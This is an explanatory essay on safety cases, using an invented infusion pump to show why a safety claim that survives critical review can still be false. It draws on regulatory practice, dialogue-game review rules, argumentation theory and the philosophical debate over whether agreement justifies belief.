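# Acceptance of a safety claim after critical review, and its truth

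## Safety claims, safety cases and the difference between accepted and true

In several industries, a company may not put a hazardous system into use until it has argued in writing that the system is safe and someone else has looked for flaws in the argument. Some form of this rule applies to offshore oil platforms, nuclear plants, railways and certain medical devices. The review usually ends when the company has answered every objection the critics raised. Should people then believe that the system is safe?

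A safety claim that has held up under fifty questions deserves more confidence than one that nobody has questioned. But the reviewers have established only that nobody taking part defeated the claim. They may have been short of time, or had the same training and so looked for the same kinds of flaws, and none of them may have thought of the flaw that matters. People easily lose sight of this because they use the word "safe" both for what reviewers have agreed to and for how a system will behave.

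### The terms

A *safety claim* is a statement that a system will not cause a stated harm, or will cause it no more often than a stated rate, in a stated use. "The pump is safe" is too vague to review. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) gives the example of an insulin pump whose top claim is that it is "adequately safe for routine use". "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. "Routine use" means use that follows the user's guide, for the conditions in the treatment guidelines, so an injury caused by ignoring the guide would not make the claim false.

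In a *safety case*, the maker or operator of a system argues step by step, citing evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Hawkins traces the idea to a series of disasters, including the fires at the Windscale nuclear reactor in 1957 and on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Safety cases have recently spread to artificial intelligence, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety frameworks. In the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, an author writes the claim as a goal and keeps breaking it into smaller goals through a strategy (the reasoning that connects the two levels), until each of the smallest goals rests directly on a piece of evidence such as a test report.

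The *proponent* is the party that puts forward and defends the safety claim, usually the maker or operator of the system. A *challenger* is a party that questions it, such as an assessor, a regulator or an outside reviewer. NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore petroleum safety regulator, separates these roles. The operator owns the safety case, and NOPSEMA decides whether to accept or reject it. People within one company can also take both roles. Hawkins wants developers to stop after each layer of the argument and look for challenges to it themselves, before an independent reviewer sees the result.

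*Acceptance* is the outcome of a review in which the challengers have no unanswered objections left and let the claim stand, under the rules of that review. Regulators write their own criteria, but some come close to this. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has to accept an offshore installation's safety case before the installation can operate, and its *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)* tell operators what its assessors look for. HSE's notes for its inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, give the test for acceptance largely as a list of things that should be absent. There should be no gap in the required information, no evidence, on the face of it, that the operator is breaking the law on major hazards without a plan to put it right, and no weakness in the search for hazards that is likely to invalidate the decisions based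 on it.

HSE says that acceptance is a professional judgement and "does not mean that the installation is safe". To "demonstrate" something in a safety case means to show it rather than prove it. Assessors base their decision on the information in the document, plus any clarifications and amendments, and do not verify it. The equipment itself is checked under a separate scheme that the operator must run, and in later inspections.

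The *truth* of a safety claim is a separate property. The claim is true if the system, in the stated use, really does stay within the limit that the claim sets, and false if it does not. *Warranted belief* is belief held to the degree that the available evidence supports. (Writers on safety arguments who follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin also use "warrant" for the reason that links data to a claim, which is a different thing.)

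How well justified we are in believing a safety claim can vary while its acceptance and truth stay the same. For example, one assessor might review a device by spending an afternoon with a summary, while six specialists might review the same device by spending a month with the source code and twenty units to break. If both reviews end with no objection outstanding, both end in acceptance, and the truth of the claim is the same in each case because the device is the same. But the second review gives much better grounds for believing the claim.

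### An invented infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes a drug into a patient at a controlled rate. A hypothetical manufacturer might make the safety claim "this pump will not deliver a fatal overdose in hospital use". *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, 2014 guidance from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, lists ways in which real pumps can deliver too much drug. A broken valve, or a pump standing much higher than the patient, can let the drug run in freely under gravity. A worn key can register the wrong dose. A nurse can enter the wrong concentration, or stop noticing warnings because the pump gives so many.

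The maker's safety case would address hazards like these one at a time. The top goal is the claim about fatal overdoses. The strategy is to argue that the maker has controlled every hazard in its hazard log, the running list of dangers it has identified. Smaller goals support this argument (a valve shuts off free flow, the software refuses doses above a limit), and test reports support those goals. The argument covers only hazards in the log, so if the log were missing one, the top goal could be false even if all the smaller goals were true.

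In this claim, "will" means that the pump would not deliver a fatal overdose in any of the conditions that hospitals predictably create. A deadly fault that those conditions could trigger therefore makes the claim false from the day the pump leaves the factory. If "will" were only a prediction, the claim could still come true because no nurse ever triggered the fault.

### True or false before anyone can tell

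The maker might also claim that the pump fails less than once in a million hours of use. Whether this is true depends on the valves, the motor, the software and how hospital staff handle the pump. An assessor who withdraws an objection or raises a bad one does not change the failure rate. The pump has a failure rate even if nobody knows what it is. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, note that experts can rarely assert with certainty that a claim of this sort is true, and that much of the uncertainty is "epistemic", meaning that it comes from what people do not know about the system.

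Testing a claim that a hospital pump fails less than once per million hours takes a long time. If failures arrive at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). If the true rate is exactly one failure per million hours, the claim is only just false, and a million-hour test would still pass without a failure about 37 per cent of the time. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, the maker needs about three million failure-free hours, which is some 340 years for one pump, or nearly three and a half years for a hundred pumps running day and night. Even then, the result holds only if the test resembles conditions in a hospital, including tired staff and constant alarms.

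Targets for aircraft and similar systems are far harder to demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that a requirement for some safety-critical systems to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour prompted their earlier work. By the same arithmetic, a hundred copies would have to run without failure for more than three thousand years to demonstrate this. The earlier paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of software in the most critical roles do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its target, because the targets often lie at or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve or show.

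One response is to rely on what happens after release. Bishop, in a separate paper, grants that testing before use cannot bound the rate of dangerous failures tightly enough for systems such as avionics. He argues that developers can still claim more safety than the tests alone support, because other safeguards may stop a failure from becoming an accident and because engineers fix the software once failures show up in operation. This argument is reasonable for a pump if patients survive the first failures. It also means that much of the evidence about the claim arrives only after the decision to deploy. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, asks that the reasons for believing a system harmless be "maximally credible (and retrospectively true)". Reviewers can judge credibility at the time of review, but they have to wait to learn whether the reasons were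 true. Rushby accepts that no method offers an absolute guarantee.

### Four combinations

Reviewers either accept a claim or reject it, and the claim is either true or false. For the invented pump that gives four outcomes.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers accept it** | Patients get a sound pump. The only cost is the review. | Patients get a pump that can kill them, and nobody knows. |
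| **Reviewers reject it** | Patients go without a sound pump, and the maker pays for delay, more tests or a needless redesign. | The maker loses its investment or mends the pump. Patients come to no harm from it. |

Wrongly rejecting a good pump does harm, especially if the pumps it would have replaced are worse. But somebody usually notices, because the maker knows its product, has money at stake, and can come back with more tests. A small firm might give up, and then the loss to patients would be nearly invisible too. Even then, the objection stays on file, and anyone can check whether it was sound.

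An accepted safety claim can be false without any sign of it in the review record. Suppose an infusion pump restarts at the previous patient's rate if a nurse changes the battery halfway through changing the rate. The hazard log does not list this fault, and no reviewer asked about it. The log has sixty entries, each with a control and a test report, and the maker answered all twelve of the reviewers' objections. The log and the answers would be the same if the pump did not have the fault.

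Use in hospitals may reveal the fault, but not reliably. Patients who die while receiving a powerful drug were often gravely ill already, so staff may not look for another cause. The FDA found that manufacturers had recorded the cause of some reported pump problems as "unknown" because they could not identify it. Later analyses traced many of these problems to design faults that the manufacturers could have corrected before sale. The agency first proposed safety cases for pumps in a 2010 draft, so most of the pumps in those reports probably never had one, and the reports don't measure how well safety cases work. They are good evidence that a design fault can get past a regulator's review and then go unrecognised even while it is causing problems. The FDA now uses field reports when it reviews safety cases, to check whether the arguments hold up.

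Sometimes a careful reader could have found the flaws in a safety case from the document itself. After the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 was lost in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and "missed the key dangers" (quoted by Hawkins). Better reviewers might have rejected it because the document was poor. The invented pump is a harder example because its paperwork is in order.

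Nobody knows how many accepted safety claims are false, because there is no body of accepted safety cases to compare with what later happened to the systems. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found little empirical evidence about the benefits of safety cases, which they attributed partly to the shortage of public examples and the difficulty of sharing data.

### Three separate questions

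People who disagree about whether a reviewed system "is safe" are often answering different questions. Some are talking about what acceptance certifies, and others about whether the safety claim is true. HSE's acceptance certifies that the document contains a reasoned case for health and safety. The FDA requires a new pump of the common type to be as safe and effective as one already legally on the market. Neither regulator certifies that a pump will not deliver a fatal overdose in hospital use.

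How far acceptance justifies believing a safety claim depends on what the challengers were in a position to find and on what the proponent did before the review. The wording of the certificate does not settle it. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the recent work on AI for neglecting what the proponent does beforehand. They complain that a system counts as safe to deploy because its developer cannot find problems with it at the time of release, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development. They are right that these are different grounds. A developer whose only evidence is that no problems were found relies entirely on the searchers' ability to find them. Careful design gives a reason that depends less on the search, but careful designers overlook things as well, and their claim can also be accepted and false.

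Whether to act on that degree of belief depends on the alternatives. Suppose the evidence warrants 95 per cent confidence in the invented pump's safety claim. A hospital whose present pumps have already overdosed patients would probably be right to switch. A hospital that has reliable pumps and merely likes the new screen would be taking a one-in-twenty chance of a deadly fault for very little benefit. Where the possible harm is much larger than the death of a patient, or permanent for a whole society, the confidence needed before acting may be far higher than either hospital would require.

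## How a review dialogue reaches acceptance

How much to trust an accepted safety claim depends partly on what it takes for a review to end. In *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, Yuan and Kelly (2011) complained that the usual notations help engineers build a safety argument but offer little help in attacking it, and that too often nobody tries to attack it. They later worked with Xu on a set of rules for the review dialogue, presented in *Computer-assisted safety argument review*. They believed these were the first such rules for safety arguments.

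The rules form a *dialogue game*, a device that logicians use to study argument. It sets whose turn it is, which moves each party may make, and how each move changes the record of statements that a party stands by. Different games suit different purposes. In what the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe call an inquiry, nobody knows the answer at the start and the participants look for it together. In a persuasion dialogue, one party tries to get the other to accept a statement. Yuan, Kelly and Xu treat the review of a safety case mainly as persuasion, with some requests for information. They describe its objective as "a mutual acceptance of their subjective positions", so by its own rules a review succeeds when the two parties agree about an argument.

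### Initiation, review and revision

A review begins with *initiation*, when the proponent sets out the safety case piece by piece in Goal Structuring Notation. The pieces are claims, strategies, evidence, statements of context, assumptions and justifications, with links between them. Each piece goes into the proponent's *commitment store*, which is both the safety case itself and the running record of statements the proponent has to defend or withdraw. The store starts empty, and only the proponent may add to it or remove from it. For the invented infusion pump, it would eventually hold the whole argument about fatal overdoses, from the top claim down to the test reports.

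In the *review* phase, the turn passes to the challenger, who has six kinds of move. The table lists the replies the rules allow to each, with made-up examples about the pump.

| Move | What the challenger does | Replies open to the proponent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-argument | Argues for an opposite conclusion | Withdraw the claim, or defend it with a further claim or a justification | Ward records show free flow with this type of valve |
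| Resolution demand | Points to commitments that seem to conflict | Withdraw one of them, or make a claim that explains the conflict | The log gives the valve a five-year life, but the service plan replaces it after eight |
| Challenge | Asks why the proponent holds something | Give a justification or a supporting claim, or withdraw | Why does the dose limit protect small children? |
| Question | Asks something with a yes-or-no answer | Claim that it is so, claim that it is not, or withdraw | Did the testers try worn keypads? |
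| Query | Asks for information | Give a claim, a context or an assumption | How did the analysts compile the hazard log? |
| Comment | Makes a remark | Add almost any kind of element, or comment in return | The test report carries an old version number |

The challenger can make any number of moves before ending the turn. Each new criticism opens a thread in a second record. Both parties can read and add to this record, but only the challenger can start a thread.

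In the *revision* phase, the proponent must respond to every item in that record before ending the turn. The argument's diagram must also be well formed, with every path ending in at least one piece of evidence. These requirements are useful because awkward questions can go unanswered in ordinary correspondence. But they ensure only that there is a reply, and the challenger still has to judge whether it is any good.

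Suppose the challenger asks how complete the hazard log is. Yuan and Kelly put this first among the questions a challenger should ask about any argument from a list of hazards. They suggest that the proponent answer by citing the analysts' experience and their use of standard methods. That is about the best answer available, though the challenger learns from it how the analysts made the list, not what is missing from it.

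The rules also permit a much weaker answer, since a proponent may reply to a query with an assumption, such as "we assume that the log is complete". In this notation, an assumption is a deliberately unsupported statement. The rules list the question, the query and the comment as replies to an assumption, but not the challenge, which is the move for asking why. A dissatisfied challenger could put the point another way in the next round or reject the case, but no rule requires them to.

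During revision the proponent can also *withdraw* a statement, either by giving up the point or by admitting "I am not sure" or "I do not know". The statement and its links then leave the commitment store, and the withdrawal counts as a response to the objection. A maker who could not defend the claim that its testers had tried every combination of keys might drop that claim and rely on a different test report. The challenger would have to notice whether the remaining argument still supported the top claim. People who tried software built on these rules noticed this difficulty and asked for a warning whenever a withdrawal affects other parts of the argument.

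Review and revision alternate until the challenger accepts or rejects the case, or the proponent withdraws it. The parties may agree beforehand on a maximum number of rounds, but the rules do not specify a verdict if the challenger still objects after the last round. There is no minimum number of rounds, so a challenger who raises no objections can accept the whole case on a first reading.

In the software, an accepted element turns green, and the symbol for a criticism disappears from the diagram once the proponent responds. A case accepted after forty criticisms could therefore end with the same green diagram as a case that received none. The software keeps the full dialogue history, so a later reader can open it to tell the two apart.

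The Nimrod safety case illustrates how much depends on which moves a challenger makes. It listed fuel leakage as hazard 73 and classed it as "Improbable" based on accident data from aircraft in service. Yuan and Kelly list questions to ask of any argument from past data, including whether the source is credible, whether other sources agree with it, and whether the system has since been modified. Each of these would have raised doubts about the Nimrod data. Haddon-Cave's review pointed out that the database might miss minor leaks, and that maintenance staff thought one kind of leak was far more frequent than the figures suggested. Engineers had also modified the aircraft so that it could refuel in flight. Yuan and Kelly think that asking such questions might have prevented the accident. The later rules would allow a challenger to ask them but would not require it.

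### What the evaluation measured

Yuan, Kelly and Xu tested the third version of their software with four people. Two safety engineers, in separate sessions of about an hour, each created a safety case and then reviewed it, playing both proponent and reviewer. Both completed the tasks without difficulty and liked the result. Two specialists in user interface design did a set of small tasks, to see how easily a beginner could learn the program, and then filled in a questionnaire. They scored each criterion between 4 and 5, with an average of 4.3, on a scale from 0 (very poor design) to 5 (perfect).

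These results are about ease of use. Nobody planted a flaw in a safety argument to see whether a reviewer would find it, or compared reviews under the rules with ordinary ones. The engineers were also reviewing arguments they had just written, which tests the interface adequately but is a poor way to test criticism. Yuan, Kelly and Xu acknowledge that a suitable framework does not guarantee the quality of the arguments in a review, which depends largely on the participants' skill. They planned to add a program to spot common fallacies such as circular reasoning. That might improve the reasoning in a safety case, but it could not identify a hazard that the case had left out.

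Interest in structured criticism has grown since then. By 2021 the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers, had a working group on dialectic argumentation, which Chinneck and Oakshott (2021) describe as "investigation of truth" in *Six Honest Serving Men for Today (Dialectic Argumentation for Assurance Cases)*. Reviewers do hope to investigate the truth, but rules like those of Yuan, Kelly and Xu determine only when the reviewers may stop.

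### When a party must retract

Reviews can end in the same way under rules from outside engineering. The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed *pragma-dialectics*, a theory of argument, from the 1980s on. It centres on the *critical discussion*, an ideal exchange in which parties try to resolve a difference of opinion by testing a standpoint under agreed rules. *Correspondence Between the Pragma-Dialectical Discussion Model and the Argument Interchange Format* (Visser, Bex and colleagues, 2011) treats the discussion's fifteen rules as a protocol that software agents could follow to test whether a standpoint is tenable.

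A critical discussion has four stages. In the *confrontation* stage, the pump's maker puts forward its safety claim and the assessor does not accept it. In the *opening* stage, they agree on who will defend and who will attack, on the rules, and on a set of premises that neither will dispute. In the *argumentation* stage, the maker defends the claim and the assessor raises criticisms. In the *concluding* stage, the maker must retract the claim if it has not defended it conclusively. If it has, the assessor must give up the doubt, and both accept the claim. A retraction does not show that the pump is dangerous, and anyone who wants to argue that it is needs a new discussion.

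"Conclusively" has a technical meaning here. When the challenger disputes a premise, the proponent can argue for it or ask that they check whether they both accepted it in the opening stage. If they did, the defence of that premise succeeds. The parties can also agree beforehand on methods for testing a premise, such as laboratory measurement, so facts about the pump can enter the discussion, but only through methods both have approved. If the maker and the assessor agreed at the start that nurses follow the user's guide, an argument resting on that premise would succeed even if nurses ignored the guide.

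Van Eemeren and Grootendorst defend this ideal on philosophical grounds, but its stated purpose is to resolve disagreement. *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model* (2006) examines how widely the model applies, and observes that people seem to use argument for other purposes too, such as inquiring into what is true.

### Sound until somebody objects

*Assurance 2.0* is a method for building and assessing safety cases, and some of its users work with software that calculates which parts of a case currently stand. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) explain how it works in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. Each step in the argument has a written justification, and the software assumes by default that the step is sound. A reviewer who disagrees attaches a *defeater*, a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. The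 designers considered having reviewers tick a box for each step once they found its justification good enough, but Bloomfield and colleagues prefer defeaters because they record why a reviewer objects, which an unticked box would not.

The software then works upwards from the bottom of the argument, marking each claim true, false or unsupported. It marks assumptions as true, and a claim that describes a piece of evidence as true if the evidence is present. A claim higher up is normally true if all the claims beneath it are true. A defeater that nobody has refuted makes the claim it affects unsupported, and this spreads to the top of the case. Even a vague doubt such as "I think there's something missing here" is enough to hold up the entire case, so objecting is easy, which is a strength of the method.

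Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an electrician who has fitted a new light. The case that the light is OK has parts for the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and a side claim that nothing else needs considering. All four have support, so the top claim is evaluated as true. Then somebody attaches a defeater to the side claim, objecting that the light might work now but fail soon. The side claim and the top claim both become unsupported, and the authors have to extend the case to cover the future. The light itself hasn't changed, because the earlier value of "true" meant that the argument was complete and nobody had objected to it.

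Developers can remove a defeater by refuting it or by changing the case or the system so that it no longer applies. They can also argue that the remaining risk is small enough to accept, which makes the defeater a residual doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. One of the case's claims is that incident monitoring detects every novel attack within a day, and there is a defeater against the evidence for it. If the doubt is significant and the developers cannot eliminate or mitigate it, the case has failed. Bloomfield and colleagues call a case "closed" once no live defeaters or gaps in the argument remain.

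A refuted defeater does not change these values. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) observes that defeaters of this kind either refute their target or leave it unchanged. A claim that barely survived a serious objection therefore ends with the same value as one that faced only weak objections. This makes it tempting to pad a case with objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that authors record their reasons for including or dismissing each defeater, so that later reviewers can check the reasoning.

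The default also lets a case pass when nobody has looked at one of its steps, which would hold up the case if each step had a box to tick. Bloomfield and colleagues expect evaluators to read every justification and developers to hunt for doubts about their own work. Their standard for a finished case, that it be indefeasible, requires confidence that no overlooked doubt could change the conclusion. But the written justifications play no part in the calculation, so the result is the same whether a reader checked them carefully and found nothing wrong or never opened the file. Adding boxes would not solve this, since people can tick them without reading.

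### Four arguments about one pump

The effect of a missing objection is easiest to see in a simpler system. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments survive when some of them attack others. His *abstract argumentation* ignores what the arguments say and lists only the arguments and which attacks which. Three arguments about the invented pump can serve as an example. The pump's software relies on a *drug library*, a stored table of drugs and their dose limits.

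- **A:** The software limits the rate, so the pump will not deliver a fatal overdose.
- **B:** The limit fails if the drug library is out of date. (B attacks A.)
- **C:** The pump checks the library at start-up. (C attacks B.)

The *grounded set* is found by accepting every argument that has no attacker, then rejecting every argument that an accepted one attacks. Any argument whose attackers are all rejected is accepted next, and the process repeats until nothing changes. C has no attacker, so it is accepted. B is rejected because C attacks it, and A is accepted because its only attacker, B, is rejected. The grounded set is therefore A and C, and reviewers who heard these three arguments would accept the safety claim.

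Fan and Toni (2014) define the grounded set exactly in *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues*. A set of arguments is *admissible* if it does not attack itself and it attacks everything that attacks it. An admissible set is *complete* if it also contains every argument that it defends, meaning every argument whose attackers it attacks. The grounded set is the smallest complete set. In the example, the empty set is not complete because it omits C, which has no attackers and so counts as defended. C alone is not complete because it omits A, which C defends by attacking B. The set of A and C is complete, and it is the grounded set.

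Now suppose that the pump has a fault, and that nobody in the review mentioned it.

- **D:** The pump skips the check after a battery swap. (D attacks C.)

D has no attacker, so D is in and C is out. B then has no surviving attacker, so B is in and A is out. The grounded set is now B and D.

```
The arguments that the review heard

   C -----> B -----> A
  in       out      in        grounded set: A, C

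The same arguments with D added

   D -----> C -----> B -----> A
  in       out      in       out       grounded set: B, D

(an arrow means "attacks")
```

The pump is the same in both drawings. On the day of the review, it skipped the check after a battery swap, so a hospital that loaded a new drug library and swapped a battery could have encountered the fault that evening. In the calculation, A falls only when somebody states D.

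A would also be rejected if D were false. Suppose the pump does run the check after every battery swap, but a confused assessor says it doesn't. The calculation still rejects A until somebody attacks D, perhaps by producing a log of the check. In a single chain like this one, the last argument is always accepted because nobody has replied to it, and whether A is accepted depends on how many arguments lie between them. The grounded set is a cautious choice among several that logicians use. These choices can differ when arguments attack each other in a circle, but there is no circle here, and A has the same status under all three that Fan and Toni study.

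A review might miss D because, for example, nobody present had ever changed a pump's battery on a ward. The rules of pragma-dialectics reflect this dependence on who takes part. A proponent who has successfully defended a standpoint is excused from defending it again only against the same opponent and under the same rules and premises, so a nurse who joined later could reopen the question.

Or the parties might have agreed at the start that the pump starts up in the same way every time. C would then rest on a shared premise, and the proponent could defend it by pointing to the list. Under the rules of Yuan, Kelly and Xu, the maker could have entered the start-up check as an assumption, and the challenger could then have asked whether it was true but not why. And if the parties had settled on two rounds, the challenger might have thought of D only after the dialogue had ended.

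None of these rules mentions whether the pump is safe. Assurance 2.0 uses the word "true", but for a value that its software calculates from the state of the argument. A rule that required challengers to accept a claim only when it is true would probably not help, because they would still have to go by what they believed to be true.

### What a "sound" dialogue proves

Some designers of dialogue games have proved mathematically that their dialogues are "sound", which is easily mistaken for a proof that the accepted claims are true. In textbook logic, an argument is sound if its conclusion follows from its premises and the premises are true. Bloomfield and colleagues use a weaker definition, in which a valid argument is sound "if we believe its premises to be true". Under that definition, two reviewers with different beliefs could disagree about whether an argument is sound even if both understand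 the word correctly.

In Fan and Toni's system, two software agents take turns. An agent may put forward a claim, a rule of inference, an assumption, or a statement that contradicts an assumption, or it may pass. Everything they contribute goes into one shared collection of arguments and attacks. The dialogue is successful if its opening claim is acceptable within that collection, by the grounded definition or one of the other two. Fan and Toni specify which moves are legal at each point and a check to run on the finished dialogue. Their soundness theorems show that if a dialogue follows those rules and passes the check, its opening claim is acceptable in the collection.

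A badly designed procedure could stop while an objection was still standing, because the parties had lost track of it or one of them was tired of talking. A sound procedure cannot certify a claim in that situation, which matters in a safety case with hundreds of claims. However, the theorem covers only what the agents put into the collection. If they had discussed only A, B and C, a sound dialogue would accept A, and D would not be a counterexample to the theorem because neither agent contributed it.

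Fan and Toni also allow for untruthful agents that put forward "made-up" rules. If the pump's maker had invented the start-up check and the challenger had not disputed it, A would still be acceptable and the dialogue would still be sound.

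## The dispute over whether agreement can justify belief

In Fan and Toni's system, a maker could fabricate a start-up check and still win a sound dialogue if nobody disputed it. Human makers and assessors can also agree on something false without any deceit. Philosophers of argument have disagreed for more than thirty years about what such an agreement is worth. Some think theorists of argument can offer a fair procedure for testing claims and should not promise more. Others think an argument is good only if it gives people reason to believe its conclusion.

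Another invented review of the infusion pump helps to compare them. Suppose the pump sounds an alarm when a nurse enters a dose above the limit in its drug library. The nurse can correct the dose, or override the alarm and start the infusion anyway. The maker argues as follows:

1. The alarm sounds whenever a nurse enters a dose above the limit.
2. Nurses never override alarms.
3. So the pump will not run at a dose above the limit.

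The maker has tested the alarm thoroughly, and the assessor asks hard questions about those tests and gets good answers. Both assume that nurses never override alarms, but nurses on some busy wards do it several times a night. The assessor has no objection left and accepts the safety claim.

### Hamblin's three standards

In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian logician Charles Hamblin compared three standards for a good argument. The *alethic* standard requires the premises to be true, the *epistemic* standard requires them to be known to be true, and the *dialectical* standard requires only that the people arguing accept them. Notes on the book from McMaster University list a matching requirement for the step from premises to conclusion, which on the dialectical standard must be "of an accepted kind".

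The maker's argument fails the alethic standard because nurses do override alarms. It also fails the epistemic standard, since nobody can know something false. But it passes the dialectical standard, because both sides accept the premises and the reasoning.

Hamblin thought the dialectical standard was the most useful in practice. A true premise will not help to convince anyone if nobody in the discussion knows it is true. People usually cannot meet a standard that requires knowledge, and *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes his remark that "we often proceed on less than knowledge". He also pointed out that one purpose of argument is to convince, and that convincing someone requires starting from something that person accepts.

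He thought some ways of securing agreement were better than others. In a passage reproduced in *four critical essays on argumentation*, he contrasts argument with threats, water torture and hypnotism, and insists that arguments from what the other side concedes still have "rational criteria of worth".

Under the dialectical standard, a safety argument would be good if the assessor accepted its premises and its steps. This is partly reasonable, because the maker writes a safety case to convince an assessor, and the case fails if the assessor rejects its premises. But patients take no part in the discussion, and the dose they receive depends on what nurses do. *The problem of truth for theories of argument* (1998), which defends the alethic standard, warns that requiring only acceptable premises "may promote an unhealthy relativism".

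### Testing a claim without justifying it

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst, the founders of pragma-dialectics, also make acceptance central, but they tie it to a procedure. They consider a way of discussing a claim reasonable if its rules help people resolve a difference of opinion by testing the claim (*problem validity*) and the parties accept those rules (*conventional validity*). Neither condition requires the parties to start from true premises.

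This follows from *critical rationalism*, Karl Popper's philosophy. Popper held that people learn by proposing ideas and trying to refute them. If a theory makes a false prediction, the theory or an assumption used with it must be wrong. If the prediction comes true, people can go on using the theory, but Popper thought that surviving a test does not show that a theory is true or even probable. Siegel (2024), in *Arguing About Arguing with Arguments*, quotes Popper's statement that our theories "can never be positively justified".

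The philosopher Hans Albert supported this outlook with an argument named after Baron Münchhausen, who boasted of pulling himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Anyone who wants a justification for every belief must also justify each justification. They can go on for ever, argue in a circle, or stop somewhere and declare that point beyond question. The pump's maker might support the claim about the alarm with a test report, the report with the instruments' calibration, and the calibration with a laboratory's certificate, but the certificate would need support too.

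Albert concluded that we should give up the demand for justification and expose our beliefs to criticism instead. Garssen and van Laar (2010), in *A Pragma-Dialectical Response to Objectivist Epistemic Challenges*, quote a version of this idea from William Bartley, a follower of Popper. Bartley asked how to arrange institutions to expose beliefs and policies to the most criticism, whether or not anyone can justify them. Safety regulators might describe their own work this way. Strictly applied, though, the idea implies that the assessor's acceptance of the pump's safety claim shows only that the claim has survived criticism so far.

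### The objection from shared mistakes

The American philosophers John Biro and Harvey Siegel raised the main objection in 1992. They imagined two voters who both believe that the most handsome candidate should win an election but disagree about who that is. The voters discuss the question without breaking any rule and agree to vote for candidate C. They have resolved their dispute, but Biro and Siegel think the result is irrational because looks are not a good reason to elect someone.

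Siegel and Biro (2010), in *The pragma-dialectician's dilemma*, restate the objection in general terms. Its steps are roughly these:

1. By the pragma-dialectical standard, an outcome is reasonable if the parties reach it by the rules from starting points they share.
2. Parties can follow every rule while sharing a starting point that is false, or one that they have no good reason to believe.
3. If they have no good reason to believe a starting point, an argument that depends on it does not justify its conclusion.
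4. So an outcome can be reasonable by the pragma-dialectical standard and still be unjustified.

"Justified" here means roughly what "warranted" has meant so far, namely supported by the available evidence. Siegel and Biro say that people who share a bad rule of reasoning can also agree on an unjustified claim. They might agree, for example, that a roulette wheel that has come up red ten times in a row is due for black. This is the gambler's fallacy, and people who commit it can lose money even if they discuss their bets politely.

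The pump review fits the argument if neither side had evidence about nurses. Every objection was answered, and the conclusion follows from the premises. But without that evidence, the maker and the assessor had no good reason to believe one of the premises, so their agreement gives nobody else a good reason to believe the conclusion.

In *Pragma-Dialectics and the Function of Argumentation*, Christoph Lumer (2010), a philosopher at the University of Siena, objects to the goal of agreement itself. He calls it "unqualified consensus" because the parties can choose any premises and rules they both like. Such agreements sometimes work out by luck. In Lumer's example, two people arrange to meet at a restaurant called Il Mangia, and they meet only because both mistake the same other restaurant for it. The maker and the assessor also share a mistake, but their plan depends on nurses, who know that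 they override alarms.

Lumer also objects that, under the pragma-dialectical rules, a party has to withdraw a claim that it cannot defend from shared premises, even if it has good evidence of its own. Suppose a nurse joined the review and claimed that her colleagues override alarms, but the others refused to accept anything she had seen on the ward as a starting point. She would have to withdraw a true and well-founded claim. Lumer (2012), in *The Epistemic Inferiority of Pragma-Dialectics*, describes such a rule as "a dictatorship of the ignorant". He prefers *justified* consensus, in which people agree on something that each of them has good reason to believe. Lumer (2026) similarly describes the standard aim of an argument as leading someone to a justified and acceptable belief.

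### Who should check the starting points

Garssen and van Laar accept that the outcome of a discussion depends on what the parties took for granted at the start, and they don't think this is a defect. People most need argument, they say, when they have no agreed way of deciding what is true. If a theorist insists that premises must be "known truths", somebody has to decide which premises qualify, and in a contentious case people disagree about that. They add that even voters who choose a candidate for good looks might turn out to be right, since good looks could be a sign of political strength. In their view, methods for checking premises should come from the disciplines, and the parties can always open a new discussion about a starting point.

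*Acceptance, Epistemic Concepts, And Argumentation Theory* (2010) similarly argues that a theory for assessing the premises of every argument would have to be a theory of practically everything. It would also have to cover moral claims, which some philosophers think are neither true nor false. This second point matters little for a safety claim, because a hospital can check, for example, whether nurses override alarms.

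The first point is a good reason not to expect a theory of argument to supply facts about nurses. But Siegel and Biro do not need a list of true premises. They could require only that people have adequate reason for the premises they rely on. Applying that requirement to the pump means asking what evidence there was about nurses and alarms, and there was none.

David Botting, who defends pragma-dialectics, replies in *Pragma-Dialectics Epistemologized* (2012) that this kind of advice is useless. People who argue sincerely already use the premises and rules they believe are justified, and they cannot check those beliefs from an independent standpoint. He quotes Hamblin's remark that the logician is "at best, a trained advocate" and not a judge. Botting is right that telling people to believe only what is justified will not help them much, but telling them to write down their evidence might,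 because a person can feel sure of something and then find they have no evidence to write down.

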